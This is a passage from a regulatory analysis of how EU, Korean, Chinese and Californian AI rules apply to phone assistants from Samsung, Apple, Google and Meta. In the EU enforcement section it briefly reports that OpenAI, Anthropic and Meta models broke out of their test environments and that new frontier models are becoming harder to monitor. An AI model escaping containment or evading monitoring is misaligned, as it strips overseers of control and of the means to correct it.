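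Deployers have to label deepfakes, which are realistic images, sound or video made or altered by AI. They must also disclose that AI wrote any text they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. So the travel agency may have to label its promotional videos. A person who uses the same phone to make a deepfake for purely personal purposes does not have to label it, because the Act exempts non-professional use. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a researcher who worries that this exemption could become an easy defence.

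Most people use consumer assistants privately, so there is often no deployer. The law then depends on the phone maker's hidden marks and on other companies' software to detect them. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface raised a different objection in Soares's article, that AI can be persuasive even when people know they are talking to it.

The Act has much stricter rules for high-risk systems. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. An ordinary phone assistant is not high-risk, so its maker has no right to such an agreement and has to rely on the standard documentation and its bargaining power. A 2026 amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also banned systems that make sexual images of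 people without their consent, which matters most for Grok.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to fill in the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

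Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, Apple and Samsung were not on the list.

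The absence of Apple and Samsung among the signatories is hard to interpret. Signing was voluntary, and it doesn't apply to companies that only build on other firms' models. But both companies train models of their own, and by the estimate used earlier, even a 3-billion-parameter phone model can take more than 10^23 operations to train. The provider of any such model on the EU market has the basic duties, whether or not it signed.

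Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on the day the Commission published its guidelines. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

The complaint about scope has some basis, since a code detailed enough to be useful will contain measures that the Act does not spell out. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because the Commission has already accepted the Code's method as adequate. A company that does not follow the Code has to devise its own method, explain why it is adequate, and wait for the Commission to assess the explanation.

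The Commission holds that the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. For a year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That benefit has expired, which makes signing somewhat less valuable.

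Signing does not prove compliance either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment mentioned above, states in its preamble that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission can therefore no longer extend the Code that way to companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

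In practice, Meta needs a substitute for the Code. Its own safety framework is the obvious candidate, but it has no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, and its risk domains do not include harmful manipulation or fundamental rights. Meta would have to show that it deals with these elsewhere, perhaps through its internal processes for harmful content.

### Two sets of supervisors

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, also changed who supervises the finished product. The AI Office already supervised all general-purpose models. It now has exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system as well:

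- Systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or the same "undertaking", an EU term for a business that can include several legally separate companies. A group cannot change its supervisor by putting its laboratory in one subsidiary and its app in another.
- Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that have themselves been designated as one, whoever trained the model.

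National authorities supervise most other systems. Applying the new rule to some familiar products gives the following results.

| Product | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini assistant | AI Office | AI Office, because Google makes both |
| Meta AI on Instagram | AI Office | AI Office, on both grounds |
| Answers in Bing that use an OpenAI model | AI Office | AI Office, because Bing is a very large search engine |
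| A Copilot feature in office software that uses an OpenAI model | AI Office | National authorities |
| A Samsung phone feature that uses a Google model | AI Office | National authorities |

Two assistants that look identical to users can therefore have different supervisors. If a phone maker replaced a licensed model with its own, supervision of its assistant could move from the national authorities to the AI Office.

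If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, who investigates depends on whether one company made both the model and the assistant. If Google made both, the AI Office can trace the fault from the product back to the training. If a phone maker bought the model from another company, a national authority examines the assistant while the AI Office supervises the model. The national authority may have to ask the AI Office to request the model's documentation on its behalf. Each company can also blame the other, and no single supervisor oversees both.

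National supervision also started slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Christoph notes that uneven resources and practice across 27 countries weakened enforcement of the EU's privacy law. A company that buys its models may face the same problem, while a rival that develops and deploys its own deals with one office in Brussels. The buyer could get lighter supervision in some countries but more paperwork overall.

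The AI Office's responsibility for same-company systems does not extend to systems "related to products" under a list of EU product laws, including the law on radio equipment, which covers phones. Someone could argue that an assistant built into a phone is related to the phone and so falls under the national authorities, even if one company made the phone, the assistant and the model. The amendment does not specify how close the relation must be. It is also unclear which authority is responsible for an assistant such as Alexa+ that uses both its owner's models and another company's.

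For AI on very large platforms, the amendment makes the Digital Services Act "the first point of entry". Supervisors start with the risk assessments, safeguards and independent audits that law already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This spares companies a second assessment of the same feature, but supervisors will first examine a new chatbot through a process designed for social networks and search.

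Lawmakers also barred supervisors from using information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other unless the company agrees, and a company under investigation has little reason to agree. So if the Commission's platform team learns from an audit that a chatbot breaks the AI Act, the AI Office may have to gather the evidence again.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue was about $5 billion, roughly 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

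A recall would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. If the Commission ordered a laboratory to withdraw its model, every phone maker that had built an assistant on it would need a replacement. Makers with a single supplier would be most exposed.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The office nevertheless used those powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

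Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, put the number above 30 and said the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. That would fit the Commission's warning to companies outside the Code. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta has had more questions than Google.

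The most advanced cases concern break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests over the summer. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office then asked both companies for more information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

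By late November it had sent further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

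Euronews (2026) asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* whether the Act covers such escapes at all, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission, however, expects providers to assess and reduce risks that arise during development as well. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do this. The argument should be easier to make for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, because the exemption covers only work before release.

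Whether the exemption covers test escapes will also matter to platform companies. Meta disclosed a similar break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 in August, although the reported inquiries name only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little power over testing, the stage at which all these incidents occurred.

Staffing may limit how many cases the office can pursue. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That focus makes sense for catastrophic risks, but it would leave less time for the consumer products that the amendment just added to the office's workload.

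In November, a group of civil-society organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about training compute and test results, Uuk reports, because the most demanding duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. A company whose model sits just below 10^25 operations has a reason to underestimate its training compute.

Under draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could be fined in 2036 for a breach it committed in 2026.

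## Samsung and phone makers under Korean and Chinese law

South Korea and China both regulate phone makers that build on other companies' AI models. Korea mainly requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In China, a company generally has to register an AI service before offering it to the public. Samsung, which sells phones in both countries, also made voluntary promises about severe risks at the Seoul summit.

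### Samsung's own framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on the phone or appliance itself. Samsung tests each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks it in an isolated environment. If the testers find a problem, the developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers then check again.

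Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a web page last updated in June 2026, also lists leaks of personal information, misuse of generated content and "dangerous information" as risks. Samsung does not define the last term, which could include help with weapons. An internal AI Governance Council oversees development and takes important issues to a committee that the chief executive chairs.

Samsung's framework has no scale for grading risks. Meta ties each risk rating to a response, whereas Samsung compares its models with reference models. This comparison can show that a model is worse than its rivals, but not how much risk is unacceptable. No test result would oblige Samsung to delay or cancel a model.

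Samsung's choice of test subjects is sensible for a phone, since a small model is far more likely to mistranslate a doctor's instructions than to help someone build a weapon. But running a model on the device removes a safeguard. Samsung may never see what people ask a model that works offline, so it can't monitor use as Meta can with Muse Spark on its servers. Testing before release therefore matters more for Samsung, but the framework sets no pass mark for it.

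The framework also falls short of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Samsung signed in Seoul, because it has no thresholds for severe risks and no plan for responding if a model crosses one. Samsung's ethics page presents the framework as fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", but the pledge is a separate and more general document from the same week.

Samsung's best defence is that its phone models are too weak to fall under the Seoul commitments. Samsung could still have stated this in its framework and described when it would start testing for catastrophic risks. METR has drafted an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI that a company in Samsung's position could follow.

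### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act regulates two kinds of company, which the law firm Shin & Kim calls AI developers and AI deployers. Developers create AI and provide it to others, and deployers use that AI to offer their own products or services.

"Deployer" has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act. In the earlier example, the EU deployer was the travel agency that used a phone maker's assistant. In Korea the phone maker would be the deployer, and the travel agency would be an ordinary user with no duty under the Korean Act to label its videos.

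The Act applies to three categories of AI, and most of the duties apply to developers and deployers alike.

| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, sound, images or video | Tell users in advance; mark the output |
| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending | Explain results; protect users; provide human oversight; keep records |
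| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents; report to the science ministry |

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that companies offering high-impact AI must try to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they build it into a product. An ordinary phone assistant will rarely be high-impact, although a health feature that counts as a medical device might be. A company whose system is both high-impact and high-performance has both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

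*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called the safety duties for high-performance AI a world first. That claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and start at a tenth of Korea's compute threshold. The ministry said in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria for this category, so the safety duties probably applied to nobody at first.

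The labelling rules affect many more products. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and it must mark what the product generates. The mark can be one that only software can read if the company also tells the user at least once that the content is AI-generated. Realistic fake sound, images and video must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise, with some leeway for artistic works.

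Park (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is about three seconds of Samsung's 2024 revenue. A company can be fined for failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobeying a ministry order. If it gives the notice but leaves the label off a deepfake, it can be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it disobeys.

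The government announced a grace period of at least one year for both these fines and fact-finding investigations, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, so it runs until at least late January 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the Act took effect, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article's criticism is fair for penalties in the first year, but the duties already apply.

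### One phone, two companies' models

Samsung both develops and deploys AI. It publishes a summary of the data used in its own generative AI. The data includes material licensed or bought from others and may include some personal information. Samsung's role as developer or deployer can therefore vary between features on the same Galaxy phone in Korea.

| Feature | Samsung's role | Google's role | Who informs the user and marks the output |
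|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's translator, on Samsung's model | Developer of the model and seller of the product | None | Samsung |
| Samsung's photo editor, on a Google model | Deployer | Developer | Samsung, on the most natural reading |
| Google's Gemini app, preinstalled | Distributor | Developer, offering its own service | Google |

The photo editor is the difficult case. Samsung is the obvious company to give the notice, because it puts its name on the feature and deals with the user. But if Google's model adds an invisible mark to each image, Samsung may only have to preserve the mark and tell the user about it. The two companies need to agree on this, because the mark is useless if the editor removes it when saving the picture.

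Responsibility for safety is less clear. If Google's model met the criteria for high-performance AI, Google would have to assess and reduce its risks. But the Act places that duty on "AI business operators", which include deployers, so on a literal reading Samsung would share the duty. It would be sensible for Samsung to monitor incidents on its own phones, but it can't examine how Google trained the model or protect weights it doesn't hold. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding companies that only use someone else's model.

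### Registration in China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there.

Under the Measures, a provider is whoever offers the service, even if the service runs on another company's model. The provider is legally responsible for generated content as its producer. A phone maker that licenses a model can't pass this responsibility to its supplier, but it can try to recover its losses under their contract.

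Formally, a provider must register only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but the authorities apply this rule broadly. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) describes registration as a requirement for any company offering generative AI to the public. The provider carries out a security assessment and registers with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If an app only calls a model that another company has registered, a lighter local procedure is usually enough. The app must then show users the model's name and registration number.

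A second set of rules, on synthetic media, covers suppliers directly. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, both its provider and the company supplying the technology must file their algorithms with the regulator, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun.

The security assessment is mainly about content. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to test a model on at least 1,000 questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse almost everything. The committee's list of risks includes discrimination and privacy, as Samsung's does, but also political content. The list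 has little in common with Meta's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

### Labels and app stores

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, assign duties to everyone who handles a piece of AI-generated content.

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider of the AI service | Add a label that people can see or hear; put the provider's name or code in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content |
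| Platform where people post content | Check the metadata and label AI-generated posts |
| Person who posts the content | Declare that AI made it |
| App store | Ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI; if so, check their materials on labelling |

The platform labels a picture as AI-generated if the metadata shows that AI made it. If only the user has declared this, the label is "possibly" AI-generated. If the platform merely detects signs of AI, the label is "suspected".

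A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. These rules are stricter on individuals than the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act, which don't require people to label deepfakes they make for personal use.

The app store's check happens when it reviews an app for listing and covers only labelling, so a store can comply without testing whether the app gives dangerous advice. But the check gives the authorities a second place to find unlabelled services.

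### A Chinese phone maker's assistant

Suppose a Chinese phone maker offers an assistant that runs the company's own small model on the phone and sends harder requests to a licensed model. The phone maker must register the assistant and is responsible for everything it generates, including answers from the licensed model. The licensed model's supplier has its own filing duties. When the assistant makes a picture, the phone maker must add a visible label and metadata. If the phone's owner posts the picture, the owner must declare that AI made it, and the social network must check the metadata.

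A phone maker that runs an app store must also ask other developers about labelling. Its own assistant comes preinstalled, so it may never go through that review. In that case, registration with the regulator is the main outside check before launch.

On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had registered seven on-device services for phones under the Interim Measures, as 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) records. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that these were the first models tailored for smartphones the regulator had cleared. They were Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, and five services from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia.

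### Apple's plans in China

Apple also needed approval from a second regulator. In October the industry ministry gave it permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). These network access permits concern the phone as a device, so a company that offers only a chatbot does not need one.

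Apple plans to launch around 18 features in China in December with iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026). The update was still in public testing on 1 December, and the final release was due later that month (AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026)). The Chinese launch does not include Siri AI, Apple's newest assistant.

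Apple and Alibaba divide the work in the test version. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) reports that users can have Siri pass some requests to Alibaba's Qwen, ask questions about photos and documents, and have Qwen write original text. The update also includes live translation, summaries of emails and notifications, and photo editing. Apple says other platforms will get the features once they have the necessary approvals.

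Apple may also have its own model in China. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apple had trained a language model for the country with Alibaba's support, according to The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions, and it was unclear how the model would work alongside Qwen. Reuters also reported in July that the service would include technology from Baidu. According to Reuters, Apple would be the first foreign company approved to offer its own model in China, but Samsung registered its service on the same day, so that claim depends on whose model Samsung uses.

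In China, Apple is responsible as provider for the service's output whether or not it trained the model, so who trained it matters less than it would in Europe. It matters more for safety testing, because the same iPhone can use different models in Shanghai and Paris. Apple learns little about how Qwen behaves from testing the European version, and the Chinese assessment covers different risks.

### Agents that operate phones

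Some assistants now act inside other companies' apps, which raises questions that rules on generated content barely address. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried out its Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, where it read the screen, pressed buttons and moved between apps as a person would. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the dispute that followed as one over the first smartphone with an AI agent embedded in its operating system.

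That made the agent hard to distinguish from the automated tools that apps try to block, according to Dao Insights' *A Chinese AI smartphone that acts on your behalf hits regulation wall*. Doubao's team soon announced limits on the agent's actions in financial apps and some games, and on its use to boost scores or collect rewards (TMTPost's *AI Assistant "Doubao" to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025)). So the first restrictions came from a dispute between companies, before China had any rules specifically for agents.

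Three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Users should keep the final decision and be able to see what an agent does, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk sectors such as health care would have mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. The guidelines are closer to a plan for regulation than to the regulations in that article's title, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions.

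In July, China's standards administration approved a project to write a mandatory national standard on AI agent security, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin. This approval only starts the drafting. The state planning agency also promised in July to speed up work on a general AI law.

For now, agents fall under China's existing rules on algorithms, data protection, cybersecurity and liability, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. If an agent pays the wrong person, it may be hard to decide whether the phone maker, the model's supplier or the payment app is at fault. Asking the user to confirm each payment would fit the principle that users make the final decision, but it would help less if the user approved a payment that the agent had misdescribed.

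## Apple's Siri AI and its reliance on Google's model

Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on 8 June 2026. It runs on Apple-branded models that Apple built with Google, and the most capable one runs in Google's data centres. Apple is clearly responsible for the assistant under EU law because it sells the product. It is less clear which company counts as the developer of the most capable model, because the companies have not disclosed how they trained it. Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the EU in a dispute over competition law.

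### Which company built what

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in January 2026. According to Converge Digest, Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, and Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for them. The companies did not disclose the terms, but press reports collected in *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* put the price at $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence.

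In June, Apple's executives described a narrower role for Google. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers, none of the Gemini app's code, and no Google Search infrastructure as a source of knowledge. Four of the five new models were trained partly on Gemini's outputs. The executives did not say whether the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was too. They said only that its quality is "similar to Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors.

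| Model | Where it runs | Google's disclosed part |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Gemini outputs for refinement |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Gemini outputs for refinement |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple chips on servers | Gemini outputs for refinement |
| ADM 3 Cloud (images) | Apple chips on servers | Gemini outputs for refinement |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Hosting; its part in training is unclear |

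According to Apple's technical description, the models "shared a common initial foundation" before they split into separate designs. Apple did the first stage of training on TPUs, chips that Google designs. It then trained the models on examples of good answers, put them through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and compressed them to suit the chips they run on. The description doesn't mention Gemini, so "based on Gemini" could mean either that Apple started from a Gemini model's parameters or that it only used Gemini's outputs to train its own models. Several of the legal questions below depend on which it was.

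Software that Apple calls the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request based on how hard the request is and how much personal information it needs. The software can draw on an index of the user's content, what is on the screen, and actions inside apps. Questions about current events go to Apple's own knowledge service. Apple therefore controls what the models can access and do on the phone, even where Google helped to build them.

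### What Apple publishes about safety

Apple's fullest account of its safety testing concerns the previous generation of models. Apple (2025) described testing the models, and each feature that used them, before release. Automated graders and people inside and outside the company judged how the models handled sensitive material in tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Apple compared the results with other companies' models. For individual features, it looked for harm to users that a general test might miss, and red teams searched for problems specific to each region. Separate "guardrail" models intercept harmful prompts.

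Apple published no scores from any of these safety tests. Its account of the 2026 models is even shorter, with one paragraph on red teaming, language-specific guardrails and training the models to respect Apple's list of sensitive subjects. Apple reports "significant progress" on its responsible AI principles but gives no figures. It is much more precise about quality, reporting that graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts and the predecessor on 8.7%.

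There are no published test results for Apple's models on weapons, hacking or loss of control, the subjects of Meta's ratings. This hardly matters for a 3-billion-parameter phone model, but it matters more for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple built for complex reasoning and for agentic work, where the model uses tools and takes several steps by itself. If Cloud Pro's quality is close to Gemini's, the tests that make sense for Gemini make sense for it too. Cloud Pro is also Apple's most capable model, so it seems to fall within the White House pledge to report on safety tests, on which Apple scored lowest of the 16 signers.

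Apple published a full technical report on its previous models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In June 2026 it promised another for "later this summer", but it appears not to have published one by early December.

Apple's privacy design makes testing before release more important. Its server system, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests without storing users' data or letting anyone, including Apple, see it. This protects users, but it seems to rule out monitoring their activity over time for signs of persistent misuse, one of the safeguards Meta added to Muse Spark. Apple would find it hard to notice someone who spread a dangerous project over fifty innocent-looking questions. It can still filter each request as it arrives, so safety depends heavily on how good the filters are, and Apple has published no measurements of them.

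Apple lets independent researchers inspect Private Cloud Compute, including the part in Google's cloud, to check its privacy claims. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on AI built into operating systems, cites a June 2026 Ernst & Young report on controls over the system that sets up these servers. Apple could commission a similar examination of its model safety tests without revealing the prompts or anyone's data.

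Apple's account of its safety work uses "we" throughout and describes no role for Google. CMOtech noted that when the companies announced the deal, they did not disclose how it would be governed. It is therefore unclear whether Google tested Cloud Pro for dangerous abilities or could object to its release.

Apple and Google have announced nothing comparable to Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand,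 though it gave approval later. Microsoft, the company with the users, could evidently start a test without asking its partner. Still, because the two companies had agreed to a review, employees who knew Microsoft had skipped it could report a breach.

### Rules for app developers

Apple also supplies its models to other companies. Through the Foundation Models framework, an app can use the same on-device model as Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The framework applies a base level of filtering to the model's inputs and outputs. Apple adds design guidelines and acceptable-use requirements, and it has given developers a toolkit for training the small model for new tasks.

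In the 2026 version, an app can now use Claude, Gemini or another company's model through the same framework, according to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*. Apps with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads can also use Apple's model on Private Cloud Compute. Apple probably set that limit more because of cost than safety, since a small app can be as dangerous to its users as a popular one.

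Apple now also offers developers a tool for testing their AI features. Apple says the tool helps developers "build confidence" before release, but it sets no minimum score that a feature must reach. A developer who adds a medical chatbot to an app is therefore largely responsible for finding out whether it gives bad advice. It is unclear whether Apple's filters still apply if the developer switches from Apple's model to another firm's, so a careful developer would repeat the tests after switching.

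### Apple under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, Apple is the provider of Siri AI as a finished system, because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. Siri AI is not available on European iPhones, but Apple is still its provider under the Act because it offers the assistant in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple therefore has the same disclosure and marking duties as the phone maker in the earlier example.

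Apple is very probably a provider of general-purpose models as well, because it gives them its own name and lets developers build on at least one of them. Apple wrote in 2025 that its small model was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge, which might support a claim that the model is too narrow to count. But in the same account, Apple praised the model's performance on "a diverse range of text tasks", from summaries to creative writing.

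Apple's server models are an even clearer case. The company trained its 2025 server model on 14 trillion tokens and compared it to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a model with a similar number of active parameters. Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so a rough estimate of the training compute for Apple's model is

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

That is 14 times the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but about a seventh of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk and a seventieth of California's threshold. Apple reports that it "significantly scaled" the first stage of training for the 2026 models. A sevenfold increase within a year would not be surprising, especially for Cloud Pro, but a seventyfold increase would be.

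Alternatively, Google could be Cloud Pro's provider. If Apple adapted a Gemini model that was already on the European market, Google would remain the provider unless Apple's changes were significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that it used more than a third of the original model's compute. Federighi's assurance that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers weakens this argument, although a modified copy would arguably fit his words. If Google built a model specially for Apple, Apple would be the provider because it had the model developed and put it on the market under its own name. Apple's emphasis on how little it shares with Google's products therefore strengthens the case that the legal duties are Apple's.

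Generating the Gemini outputs adds little to the count. If a Gemini model that uses 100 billion parameters per token wrote 1 trillion tokens of training material for Apple, this would take 2 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is more than the estimate for training a phone model, but 2% of the systemic-risk threshold.

Which company is the model's provider also affects who supervises Siri AI. If Apple is the provider of both the model and the assistant, the EU's AI Office supervises both, unless the exception for AI related to certain physical products applies. If Google is the model's provider, a national authority would normally supervise Siri AI, while the AI Office would supervise Google as the model's provider.

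### Apple under California's SB 53

Apple's revenue far exceeds the threshold for California's upper tier, so its status depends on whether it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The four models trained on Gemini's outputs are unlikely to meet that test, because the Act counts the operations used in a model's own training and later modifications, and training Gemini, a separate teacher model, does not naturally fit either category.

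Cloud Pro is the only serious candidate for exceeding the compute thresholds. Before its launch, the press reported a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, but Apple has not confirmed that this is Cloud Pro. If it is, its training compute could fall almost anywhere from below the EU's threshold to above California's, depending on how many parameters it uses at a time and how many tokens it was trained on. The two token counts here are illustrative, and the lower one matches Apple's 2025 server model.

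| Parameters used per token | With 14 trillion tokens | With 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 120 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 36 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |

Developers usually design models of this size to use only a small share of their parameters at a time, and that design would keep Cloud Pro below California's threshold. Even if the model exceeds the threshold, Apple can argue that Google did the expensive training and that adapting another company's finished model does not normally make a company a frontier developer.

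The opposite argument rests on Apple's own phrase, "custom-built". SB 53 also covers a company that initiated the training of a frontier model. If Apple ordered the training run, chose the data and paid for the chips, it arguably initiated the training and used the computing power, even though the chips belonged to Google. A cloud-computing contract would support this reading better than a licence for a finished model would. The Act has no rule for dividing one training run between two partners.

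| Undisclosed fact | Effect under the AI Act | Effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Cloud Pro began as a Gemini model already on sale | If so, Google probably remains the provider unless Apple changed it substantially | If so, Apple is probably not a frontier developer |
| Who ordered and ran the training | Apple is the provider if it had the model developed for itself | Apple could be a frontier developer if it initiated the run |
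| Total training compute | Above 10^25, the provider has systemic-risk duties | Above 10^26, the developer needs a safety framework if its revenue is large enough |

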